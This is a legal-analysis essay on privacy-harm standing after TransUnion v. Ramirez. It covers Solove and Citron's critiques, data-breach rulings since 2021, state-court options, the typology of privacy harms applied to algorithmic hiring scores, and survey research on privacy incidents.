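In *Standing and Privacy Harms*, Solove and Citron (2021) reject the whole basis of *TransUnion*. They argue that before the 1970s, federal courts generally asked whether a plaintiff had a legal right, not an injury in fact. The Supreme Court introduced injury in fact in 1970 as an additional way to establish standing, then gradually required it of every plaintiff.

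In his dissent, Thomas noted that the First Congress let copyright holders collect statutory damages without proving a monetary loss. He also cited an 1813 opinion in which Justice Joseph Story rejected a patent infringer's argument that merely making a machine caused no damage. Story reasoned that every violation of a right "imports some damage."

Kavanaugh argued that until the twentieth century Congress rarely authorized unharmed people to sue, so the Court had little reason to discuss the issue. The law professors Ann Woolhandler and Caleb Nelson had defended standing doctrine more fully in *Does History Defeat Standing Doctrine?* (2004), showing that early American courts limited who could sue, especially by stopping private individuals from enforcing the public's rights. This is good evidence that standing is not a recent invention, but it supports Thomas more than Kavanaugh, because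 the old limits did not generally stop people from suing over violations of their own rights.

On the narrow question in *TransUnion*, Solove and Citron have the better historical argument. They are less convincing when they warn that the Court's logic could end many copyright suits, because a judge could easily treat copying as an invasion of property, like trespass, which is one of the most traditional harms. Solove and Citron also doubt that the Court would go that far, but they attribute this to the likely effect on the media industry.

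### Close to what?

Even if some injury is necessary, Solove and Citron think the "close relationship" test is too vague because it doesn't specify how close a plaintiff's harm must be to a traditional one. The tradition also keeps changing. Kavanaugh listed intrusion upon seclusion and the disclosure of private information as traditional harms, but the privacy torts grew out of an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. The first court to consider the idea rejected it, and the torts became well established only in the mid-twentieth century.

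Kavanaugh admitted that the requirement "can be difficult to apply in some cases." Judges often reason by analogy, and Solove and Citron's own method for data breaches leaves some cases that "could go either way." But vagueness is more serious in a constitutional test, because a judge who finds the resemblance too weak can override a statute. Kagan suggested a more predictable rule, under which courts could refuse a suit only if Congress could not reasonably have thought the suit would help compensate for the harm or prevent it.

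Solove and Citron also think the majority chose the wrong comparison. Intrusion upon seclusion does not require disclosure. A landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom has intruded even if he shows the footage to nobody. They ask why the FCRA plaintiffs should need to prove disclosure when victims of intrusion do not.

The tort of intrusion shows that a privacy harm can exist without disclosure, but it doesn't show that the TransUnion plaintiffs suffered such a harm. They had compared their own injury to defamation, which does require publication. TransUnion's mistake was also not much like prying, since the company did a poor job of matching names it already had against a government list.

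Their account of how false records affect behavior is more persuasive. People who know that a credit report links them to terrorism may put off applying for a loan or a job until someone corrects it, and by then the job may be gone. That is a real loss even if no employer ever sees the report. But like distress, it occurs only if the person knows about the error. TransUnion had mailed every class member a letter about the match, and Kagan thought it odd to suppose that people who had asked for their credit files would not open the envelope. She was surely right about most of them, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence at trial about anyone except Ramirez.

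### What Congress gave and took away

The last objection is that the Court took over a decision that belonged to Congress. When Congress passed the FCRA in 1970, it gave consumers a right to sue and in return restricted their state-law claims for defamation and invasion of privacy, which now generally require "malice or willful intent to injure." In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Citron and Solove wrote that the Court had turned this trade into "a gift to defendants" and left plaintiffs with nowhere to sue.

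This argument is weaker than it first appears. The 6,332 class members would have had trouble suing for defamation even without the FCRA, because they could not prove that TransUnion had published anything about them. The 1,853 who might have had a defamation claim kept their federal claim. Congress added the right to fixed damages without proof of loss in 1996, so it was not part of the original trade. Plaintiffs without standing in federal court can still bring FCRA claims in state court.

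The broader complaint about legislative power is harder to dismiss. Kagan wrote that the Court had never held that Article III barred a specific class of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue. Solove and Citron add that agencies have too few staff to enforce every privacy law, so Congress relies on private suits for some of the enforcement.

Kavanaugh saw private enforcement as the problem. He imagined a Hawaii resident suing a factory for polluting land in Maine, under a statute that offers damages to anyone. He argued that this plaintiff would be enforcing the law on the public's behalf, a job the Constitution gives to the executive branch. Executive officials decide which violations are worth pursuing and answer to voters, unlike private plaintiffs and their lawyers.

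The worry about the plaintiff in Hawaii is reasonable, but it applies much less to the 6,332 class members, because TransUnion had marked each of their files with an alert that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. They had a personal interest in the violation even if nobody else had seen the alert yet.

### How far does Thomas's dissent help?

Solove and Citron quote Thomas repeatedly, but his theory is narrower than theirs. As in *Spokeo*, he would let people sue without proving harm only when the defendant owed the duty to them individually. All three FCRA duties in *TransUnion* qualified, since a credit bureau owes accuracy to the person the report describes, and a full file and a summary of rights to the person who requests them. But a law requiring every company to publish an annual privacy audit might well create a duty only to the public, and Thomas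 would still require damage in that case.

Congress could try to avoid this by giving each citizen a personal right to the audit. Kavanaugh made the same point with an imaginary law that gave every American a right to clean air and $100 from any business that polluted anywhere. Thomas's limit does very little if a statute's wording determines whether a right is personal, but if judges look beyond the wording, they are again deciding which statutory rights are good enough. His theory also wouldn't do much for breach victims who sue for negligence, because negligence requires damage anyway.

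Solove and Citron also value private suits as a way to enforce the law for everyone, which is close to the kind of suit Thomas would restrict. A footnote in his dissent may help them more than his main argument. It cites research on six statutes from the First Congress that let private informers sue over conduct that harmed the public and share the penalty with the government. Kagan's rule fits their view even better, because it treats preventing harm as a sufficient reason to sue.

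### Separating compensation from deterrence

In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove question why plaintiffs should have to prove harm when a lawsuit is not meant to compensate anyone. They distinguish compensation from deterrence and from equity, which means putting things right in other ways, such as through a court order. Requiring proof of harm makes sense when the goal is compensation, because the award should depend on the plaintiff's loss. When the goal is deterrence, the award should be whatever amount best discourages future violations. When the goal is equity, a judge should ask only whether the court can fix or ease the problem. For example, if a company breaks its privacy policy, the judge could order it to keep its promise and pay the plaintiff's legal fees, plus a modest sum for the trouble of suing.

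Solove and Citron argue that the harm requirement distorts even the cases that plaintiffs win. In a suit over iPhone apps that collected personal data without consent, a court found harm because sending the data drained the phones' batteries and used up storage. A reviewer of the article in Jotwell asked whether anyone had sued because of the battery. The requirement can let people with a trivial but tangible loss into court while keeping out people with a more serious but less tangible injury.

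Their hardest example is *Stoops v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2016). The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts telemarketing calls and lets people collect $500 for each violation, or up to three times that if it was willful or knowing. Melody Stoops bought 35 cell phones to catch illegal callers and sue them. The court dismissed her case, reasoning that calls she wanted to receive had not invaded her privacy.

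Citron and Solove say that Stoops was harmed, but that she should be able to sue even if she wasn't, because Congress wanted individuals to enforce the law. They have good evidence that this was needed, since in one year the Federal Communications Commission received 47,704 complaints about such calls and issued 23 citations. Their claim that she was harmed is much less plausible, because she had gone to some expense to get the calls. It would be simpler to admit that she was a bounty hunter and defend the use of bounties to enforce the law. But Kavanaugh had exactly that sort of plaintiff in mind, so after *TransUnion* Congress probably could not get her into federal court by rewriting the statute.

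A judge who sets a penalty to deter violations would still need to estimate the harm, although the estimate could be a rough total and no individual plaintiff would have to prove a share of it. Economists usually calculate a deterrent penalty by dividing the harm a violation causes by the chance of catching it. If a violation costs the public $1 million and regulators or plaintiffs catch one in four, the penalty should be $4 million. Citron and Solove ask for the "optimal" amount but do not explain how a court would find it.

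Solove and Citron acknowledge problems with class actions. Lawyers often earn large fees while their clients receive very little, and some companies pay just to end a case. Compensation can also far exceed what deterrence requires. Paying a billion people a few cents each would barely help them but could bankrupt a company or frighten others into abandoning useful services.

Separating the goals would let a judge choose one sensible total instead of multiplying a small sum by millions of people. Citron and Solove also suggest that legislatures let judges dismiss a suit if a regulator has already done enough to deter the violation. But most of these changes would require new statutes, because many existing ones fix a minimum for each person or violation. In the FCRA case, the Ninth Circuit used due process to cut the punitive damages but did not reduce the statutory damages.

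Congress could write such a law, but it cannot guarantee that federal courts will hear the resulting suits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Lessons for a Federal Private Right of Action in US Privacy Law* noted that several proposed federal privacy laws would define harm broadly and let individuals sue over most violations. After *TransUnion*, plaintiffs in federal court must still show a concrete injury, however broadly a law defines harm. Injunctions are the easiest part of the proposal to reconcile with the ruling, because a sufficiently serious risk of harm can still support one.

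### Breach victims in the appeals courts since 2021

Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs* predicted that *TransUnion* would limit class actions over data breaches. The decision has limited them less than the firm expected, mainly because appeals courts have generously applied the exception for separate harms.

In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a ransomware gang had stolen a company's employee records and posted them on the dark web. Jennifer Clemens, a former employee, had not suffered any fraud, but the Third Circuit held that she could seek damages because the risk of fraud was substantial and had already caused her distress and expense. The same court had decided *Reilly*, and it now accepted much of what Solove and Citron had proposed in 2018.

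The First Circuit went a little further in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy* (2023). Someone had used one plaintiff's stolen data to file a false tax return, which was clearly an injury. The other plaintiff reported no misuse, but the court accepted the time she had spent protecting herself as a separate harm.

In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit held that a former employee's spending on precautions was a concrete harm, and that the exposure of her Social Security number to a hacker was itself a concrete harm, similar to the public disclosure of private facts. The comparison is loose, since that tort normally requires disclosure to the public at large and a hacker may keep the data to himself, but *TransUnion* does not require an exact match.

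These courts still expect a serious risk before they count precautions as an injury, so people who know only that their data is missing remain in a weak position. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), the Fourth Circuit let people sue if their driver's license numbers had appeared on the dark web and turned away those whose numbers had not. Kavanaugh drew a similar line between reports that lenders had received and files that stayed at TransUnion. The Fourth Circuit's test is easy to apply, but it makes standing depend on where a thief sells the data and whether anyone finds the listing.

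### State courts as an alternative

Thomas warned that TransUnion's success might be a "pyrrhic victory," because Article III does not bind state courts, which can hear many federal claims. Companies often prefer federal court and can usually move a federal claim there. But if the plaintiff has no standing, the federal judge must send the case back. A company that persuades a federal judge that nobody was hurt may therefore have to defend the same class action in state court.

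This gives plaintiffs with a statutory claim but no obvious injury a good reason to start in state court. Some states are open to such suits. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without proving harm beyond the violation itself, because private suits were "integral" to the legislature's aims. California's consumer privacy law also lets people sue over certain data breaches.

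Other state judges have been more cautious. Solove and Citron predicted in 2021 that federal standing rules would influence state courts that were free to ignore them, and a California appeals court soon proved them right. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a job applicant sued in state court after his FCRA suit failed in federal court for lack of standing. The court held that he needed a concrete injury there too. Breach victims who sue for negligence also have less to gain from moving to state court, since they must prove damage either way.

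## 2022 to 2026: the typology of privacy harms and algorithmic injury

TransUnion's terrorist alerts came from a program that compared names poorly. Employers, lenders and landlords now use much more complex programs to judge people. These can cause algorithmic injury, meaning harm from an automated system's inference, score, decision or output about a person. Citron and Solove end *Privacy Harms* with a typology of privacy harms that covers most of the ways a score can hurt someone, though the article is not specifically about algorithms. They wanted to show judges why each type is a real harm and where courts already accept it.

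### From privacy problems to privacy harms

Solove was already known for a different list, *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), which sorted sixteen privacy problems into four groups: collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's private lives. Surveillance, for example, is a collection problem, and combining scattered facts about a person is a processing problem.

The typology instead sorts the effects on people. As Citron and Solove note, many of the problems in the taxonomy can lead to the same harm. An employer that tracks applicants online and one that buys their shopping records create different problems, but an applicant could miss out on a job in either case. The typology is more useful than the taxonomy in a lawsuit, where a judge has to ask what happened to the plaintiff.

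A Jotwell review listed the fourteen types of harm in an early draft, which included a separate "data quality" harm for inaccurate records. Solove explained on his blog that readers had found the list unwieldy and many of the categories overlapping. The published version has seven main types and puts inaccurate data under reputational harm. Solove gave no separate reason for that change, but the overlap is clear enough, since a false credit report harms someone mainly when a lender believes it.

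The drawback of treating inaccurate records as a reputational harm is that it makes *TransUnion*'s comparison with an unsent letter look natural, because a falsehood usually has to reach someone else before it can damage a reputation. In 2021, Solove and Citron had used the idea of data quality harms to criticize that ruling.

The table summarizes their account of the case law, most of which predates *TransUnion*.

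| Type of harm | Example | How courts have treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A data broker sells a woman's work address to a man who then kills her | Accept bodily injury; often reject the mere risk of it |
| Economic | An identity thief runs up debts in someone's name | Accept even small losses of money; rarely accept lost time |
| Reputational | LinkedIn sends users' contacts repeated invitations in their names | Long accepted; divided over inaccurate records |
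| Psychological: emotional distress | A person feels humiliated when someone publishes private facts | Accept it under the privacy torts; skeptical elsewhere |
| Psychological: disturbance | A telemarketer makes unwanted calls | Usually accept it for calls; divided over text messages |
| Autonomy: coercion | A clinic refuses treatment unless patients agree to marketing | Few cases; Citron and Solove expect acceptance |
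| Autonomy: manipulation | A campaign uses personal data to exploit voters' weaknesses | Few private suits |
| Autonomy: failure to inform | An employer rejects an applicant without showing her the background check | Divided |
| Autonomy: thwarted expectations | A bank sells customer data despite its privacy policy | Usually reject it unless a statute bars the sharing |
| Autonomy: lack of control | A cable company keeps data it should have deleted | Divided |
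| Autonomy: chilling effects | Users of a dating app stop disclosing their HIV status | Sometimes accept it when free speech or association is at stake |
| Discrimination | A hiring service marks women down for fertility problems | Privacy torts ignore it; some statutes address it |
| Relationship | A doctor reveals a patient's secrets | Accept it for some professionals; rarely for companies |

### The harms closest to algorithms

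Citron and Solove argue that inaccurate data is harmful before anyone acts on it. They compare it to a guest who throws your clothes on the floor and tracks dirt through the house. The house is worth as much as before, but you have to clean it up and may not want visitors until you do. The analogy works well for people who have found an error in their records, but it is less convincing for those who haven't, because they don't experience the disruption.

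Citron and Solove's better example is *Sarver v. Experian* (2004). A credit report wrongly mentioned a bankruptcy, and the court found no actual damages because Sarver had not yet applied for credit elsewhere. They ask whether he should have had to apply for a loan just to be turned down. They also point out that the Supreme Court chose a poor example of a harmless error, a wrong zip code, because people can infer a lot about race, religion and income from a zip code. The error matters even more when a program uses the zip code to calculate a score.

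Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing their ability to think a choice through. It is harder to litigate than coercion because the victim may not notice it. Citron and Solove cite the law professor Shaun Spencer, who defines manipulation as intentionally exploiting a bias or vulnerability and doubts that plaintiffs could prove it caused their losses. Intent is a further difficulty with algorithms, because a program that learns to maximize sales might target people when they are tired or lonely without anyone at the company planning it.

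Failure to inform has produced more useful rulings. In *Robertson v. Allied Solutions* (2018), an employer obtained a background check on a job applicant without giving her the copy that the FCRA requires. The Seventh Circuit found standing because she had lost the chance to respond, which she might have used to put even accurate facts in a better light. The same year, in *Long v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, the Third Circuit also found standing for the missing reports, but it found no harm in the employer's failure to tell applicants their rights, because they had learned enough to sue on time. Citron and Solove object that nobody could enforce the duty under this reasoning, since anyone who sues evidently knows their rights.

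*TransUnion* has made such claims riskier. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* notes that many newer privacy laws let consumers see the data a company holds on them. That right resembles the FCRA right to a complete credit file, so a violation alone may not give a consumer standing to sue.

Rulings on lack of control often depend on whether the defendant shared the data. In *Rivera v. Google* (2018), a federal judge in Illinois found no standing where Google had stored people's biometric data without consent but had not shared it. But in *Eichenberger v. ESPN* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted the sharing of personal data with a third party as a harm.

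Even sharing data may not be enough for standing when a company uses the data to build a system rather than to judge the plaintiff. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), a patient sued the University of Chicago and Google over medical records the university had provided for machine learning. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the trial judge had dismissed one claim for lack of standing and the rest for failure to state a claim. The Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal on standing alone. The university had anonymized the records, and the patient did not allege that Google had tried to identify him. People whose data only helped train a model will often be in the same position.

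Discrimination is probably the most serious of these harms and the hardest to detect. Citron and Solove stress that it causes stigma as well as lost opportunities, and that a rejected applicant cannot know whether a hiring service used information about, for example, her fertility. Federal law bars employers from requesting genetic information and limits the medical questions they can ask, but a program might infer an illness from data that seems unrelated to health.

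### A hypothetical: four job applicants

Suppose an employer buys scores from a vendor whose software rates applicants from 0 to 100, and that the FCRA covers those scores.

The software confuses Ana with a namesake who has a fraud conviction and gives her a 20. The employer sees the score and rejects her. The score harms her reputation, and it also harms her economically if it is the reason she was rejected. She very likely has standing, because the vendor sent damaging false information about her to someone else, as TransUnion did with 1,853 class members. Like Robins in *Spokeo*, she would not need to prove that she had lost a job to have standing. She would need to prove it to recover lost wages, but the employer may say that it had better candidates anyway.

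Her case would be weaker if the software had made no factual mistake and had only predicted that she would quit within a year. The prediction might be baseless, but it is not clearly false, so her case would resemble defamation less closely.

Ben also gets a false score, but the employer cancels the opening before the vendor sends the score. This is the inaccurate-data harm. He would probably lose a suit for damages, like the 6,332 people whose alerts stayed at TransUnion. If he found out and suffered distress or spent money correcting the record, some appeals courts might let him sue. He could also seek an injunction if the vendor was about to send the score to another employer.

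Ben's case would be much stronger if the employer were still hiring and the vendor forwarded only the fifty highest scores. Ben's false score would never leave the vendor, so the employer would never consider him. He would lose a chance at a job, which is an economic harm, even though no third party saw anything false about him. A judge who looked only for disclosure would miss this harm.

Chloe's score is accurate, but the employer rejects her without telling her it used a score. Her harm is failure to inform. *Robertson* helps her if she could have explained, for instance, that her score was low because she spent two years caring for a parent. After *TransUnion*, she would be wise to allege what she would have told the employer and how it might have changed the decision. If she would have said nothing, a court would probably dismiss the claim as a bare procedural violation. She also needs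 a law that entitled her to be told, so it matters that the FCRA applies.

Dev belongs to a group that the software marks down slightly. Without the bias he would have had a 10 percent chance of an interview, but with it he has an 8 percent chance, and he doesn't get one. His harm is discrimination, where the typology is least useful for proof. Among 1,000 applicants like Dev, a fair system would have selected 100, and this one selects 80. Of the 920 it rejects, a fair system would also have rejected 900. If the bias helped nobody in the group, there is only about a 2 percent chance that Dev would have got an interview without it, far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts normally require.

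Dev may still have standing. In a 1993 case about Jacksonville's rules for awarding city contracts, the Supreme Court held that unequal treatment can itself be the injury, so the challengers did not have to prove they would have won a contract. Jacksonville's rules were written down, but Dev must first show that the software treated him worse because of his group. A class action would be even harder after *TransUnion*, because the bias may not have affected every member's score.

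Compensation in proportion to the lost chance, which Solove and Citron favored for data breaches, would suit Dev's group quite well. If an interview was worth $5,000 on average, the twenty lost interviews were worth $100,000, and each of the 1,000 applicants would receive $100. A court could therefore make the vendor pay roughly the right amount without knowing who was owed an interview, although the 80 people who got one would also receive $100.

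A judge can use the types of harm to identify what sort of loss to look for, but they do not show that the plaintiff suffered it or that the defendant caused it. Ana's false conviction could have come from a court clerk, a data broker or the vendor's matching software, and the employer might never have read her score. The companies she wants to sue usually hold the evidence. Dev's case is even harder to prove, because he needs to compare his score with those of other applicants and know which groups they belong to.

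### Does it help to call these privacy harms?

That comparison requires sensitive information about many other people, who may not want to share it. In *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, Angel and Calo (2024) use this sort of conflict to criticize Solove's whole approach. They argue that because he refuses to define privacy, the field accepts any problem that enough courts and scholars call a privacy problem, and has no way to settle conflicts among those problems. Discrimination and manipulation were missing from the 2006 taxonomy but appear in the 2022 typology, even though scholars had been writing about both for decades. They add that unfair procedures in automated decisions are still missing.

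Angel and Calo's comparison is a little unfair, since the taxonomy lists problems and the typology lists harms. They also overstate the omission of unfair procedures. Citron and Solove liken failing to tell people how their data is used to denying them their day in court, which is very close to a complaint about procedure. But Angel and Calo are right that neither list has a clear test for what belongs on it.

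Most of their essay is about classification, but one argument bears directly on standing. They warn that a skeptical judge may discount a harm once someone calls it a privacy harm, because courts already demand more proof of harm in privacy cases than in others. Dev should therefore lead with discrimination law, which already recognizes unequal treatment as an injury.

Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, replies that narrow definitions do more damage. He argues that judges who think of privacy as secrecy overlook other harms. He also argues that judges in data breach cases say the law does not compensate pure distress because they don't know or think of the privacy torts, which do compensate it. He cites *TransUnion* as well, but the breach cases support him better because the plaintiffs in *TransUnion* had relied on defamation.

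Solove and his critics worry about different mistakes by judges, and neither side measures which mistake is more common. In practice, a plaintiff can often avoid choosing between the two positions by describing the same facts both ways.

### Other tests for standing

In *Privacy Standing*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone proposes a test for standing. Judges would ask whether the plaintiff lost privacy, whether the loss harmed values that privacy protects, and whether tort law or a statute makes that harm actionable. Under this test, not every loss of privacy would support a lawsuit. The protected values include autonomy, dignity and control over personal information, according to Caprice Roberts's review in Jotwell.

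Cofone also argues that a privacy injury can be a matter of probability. Roberts describes a graph with a wide, flat curve for a person in little danger of injury and a steep, narrow one for a person in grave danger. He compares such injuries to pollution. Harm from pollution may appear long after its cause and be hard to trace, but courts have sometimes found standing in those cases.

This would help people whose data allows accurate guesses about them, such as a woman whose purchases reveal a pregnancy. It is less clear that it would help Ana or Ben, because a company that becomes confident of something false has arguably learned nothing about them. A judge might therefore stop at the first question and find no loss of privacy. Cofone's method separates privacy from other interests more cleanly than the typology does, but it may wrongly exclude some algorithmic injuries. It also has to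 overcome the Court's view in *TransUnion* that a risk alone does not support damages.

More recent work disagrees about how much *TransUnion* should exclude. Hua (2026) is concerned that it may block suits under data privacy statutes, which often protect people from new kinds of injury with no close historical parallel. A suit to enforce a right to an explanation of an automated score would be an obvious example. Ten Eyck (2025) is concerned instead about mass litigation in California over website chat features, much of it based on potentially illusory claims, and proposes reading *TransUnion* to deny standing for most intangible harms. That may be sensible for visitors who lost nothing by using a chat window, but applied generally, it would also deny standing to Chloe, even if she had a good answer to the employer's concerns.

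### What people report

In *Beyond the Legal Lens*, Chapman, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested the typology against ordinary experience. In January 2025 they surveyed Americans online about privacy incidents and sorted 369 reports from 151 people by type of harm, allowing several types per report. They do not analyze standing.

Autonomy harms appeared in 37 percent of the reports, including lack of control in 25 percent and failure to inform in 10 percent. Only two reports involved economic harm and one involved physical harm. Half described a loss of psychological safety, such as fear of future fraud or a sense of constant surveillance. The researchers added this as a new category, though much of it seems to fit under emotional distress, which Citron and Solove define to include fear and anxiety.

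The results support Solove and Citron's view that courts focus on harms that are fairly unusual among privacy incidents. But they don't show that all the participants' fears were reasonable. Some participants believed their phones were listening to them. The researchers thought this belief was probably wrong, and such a fear might well fail Solove and Citron's reasonable-person test.

Only one report involved discrimination. It came from a person who thought a bank's website was changing a loan offer based on irrelevant background details. The survey could count only what people had noticed, and someone in Dev's position would have had nothing to report, so the low count doesn't show that discrimination is rare.
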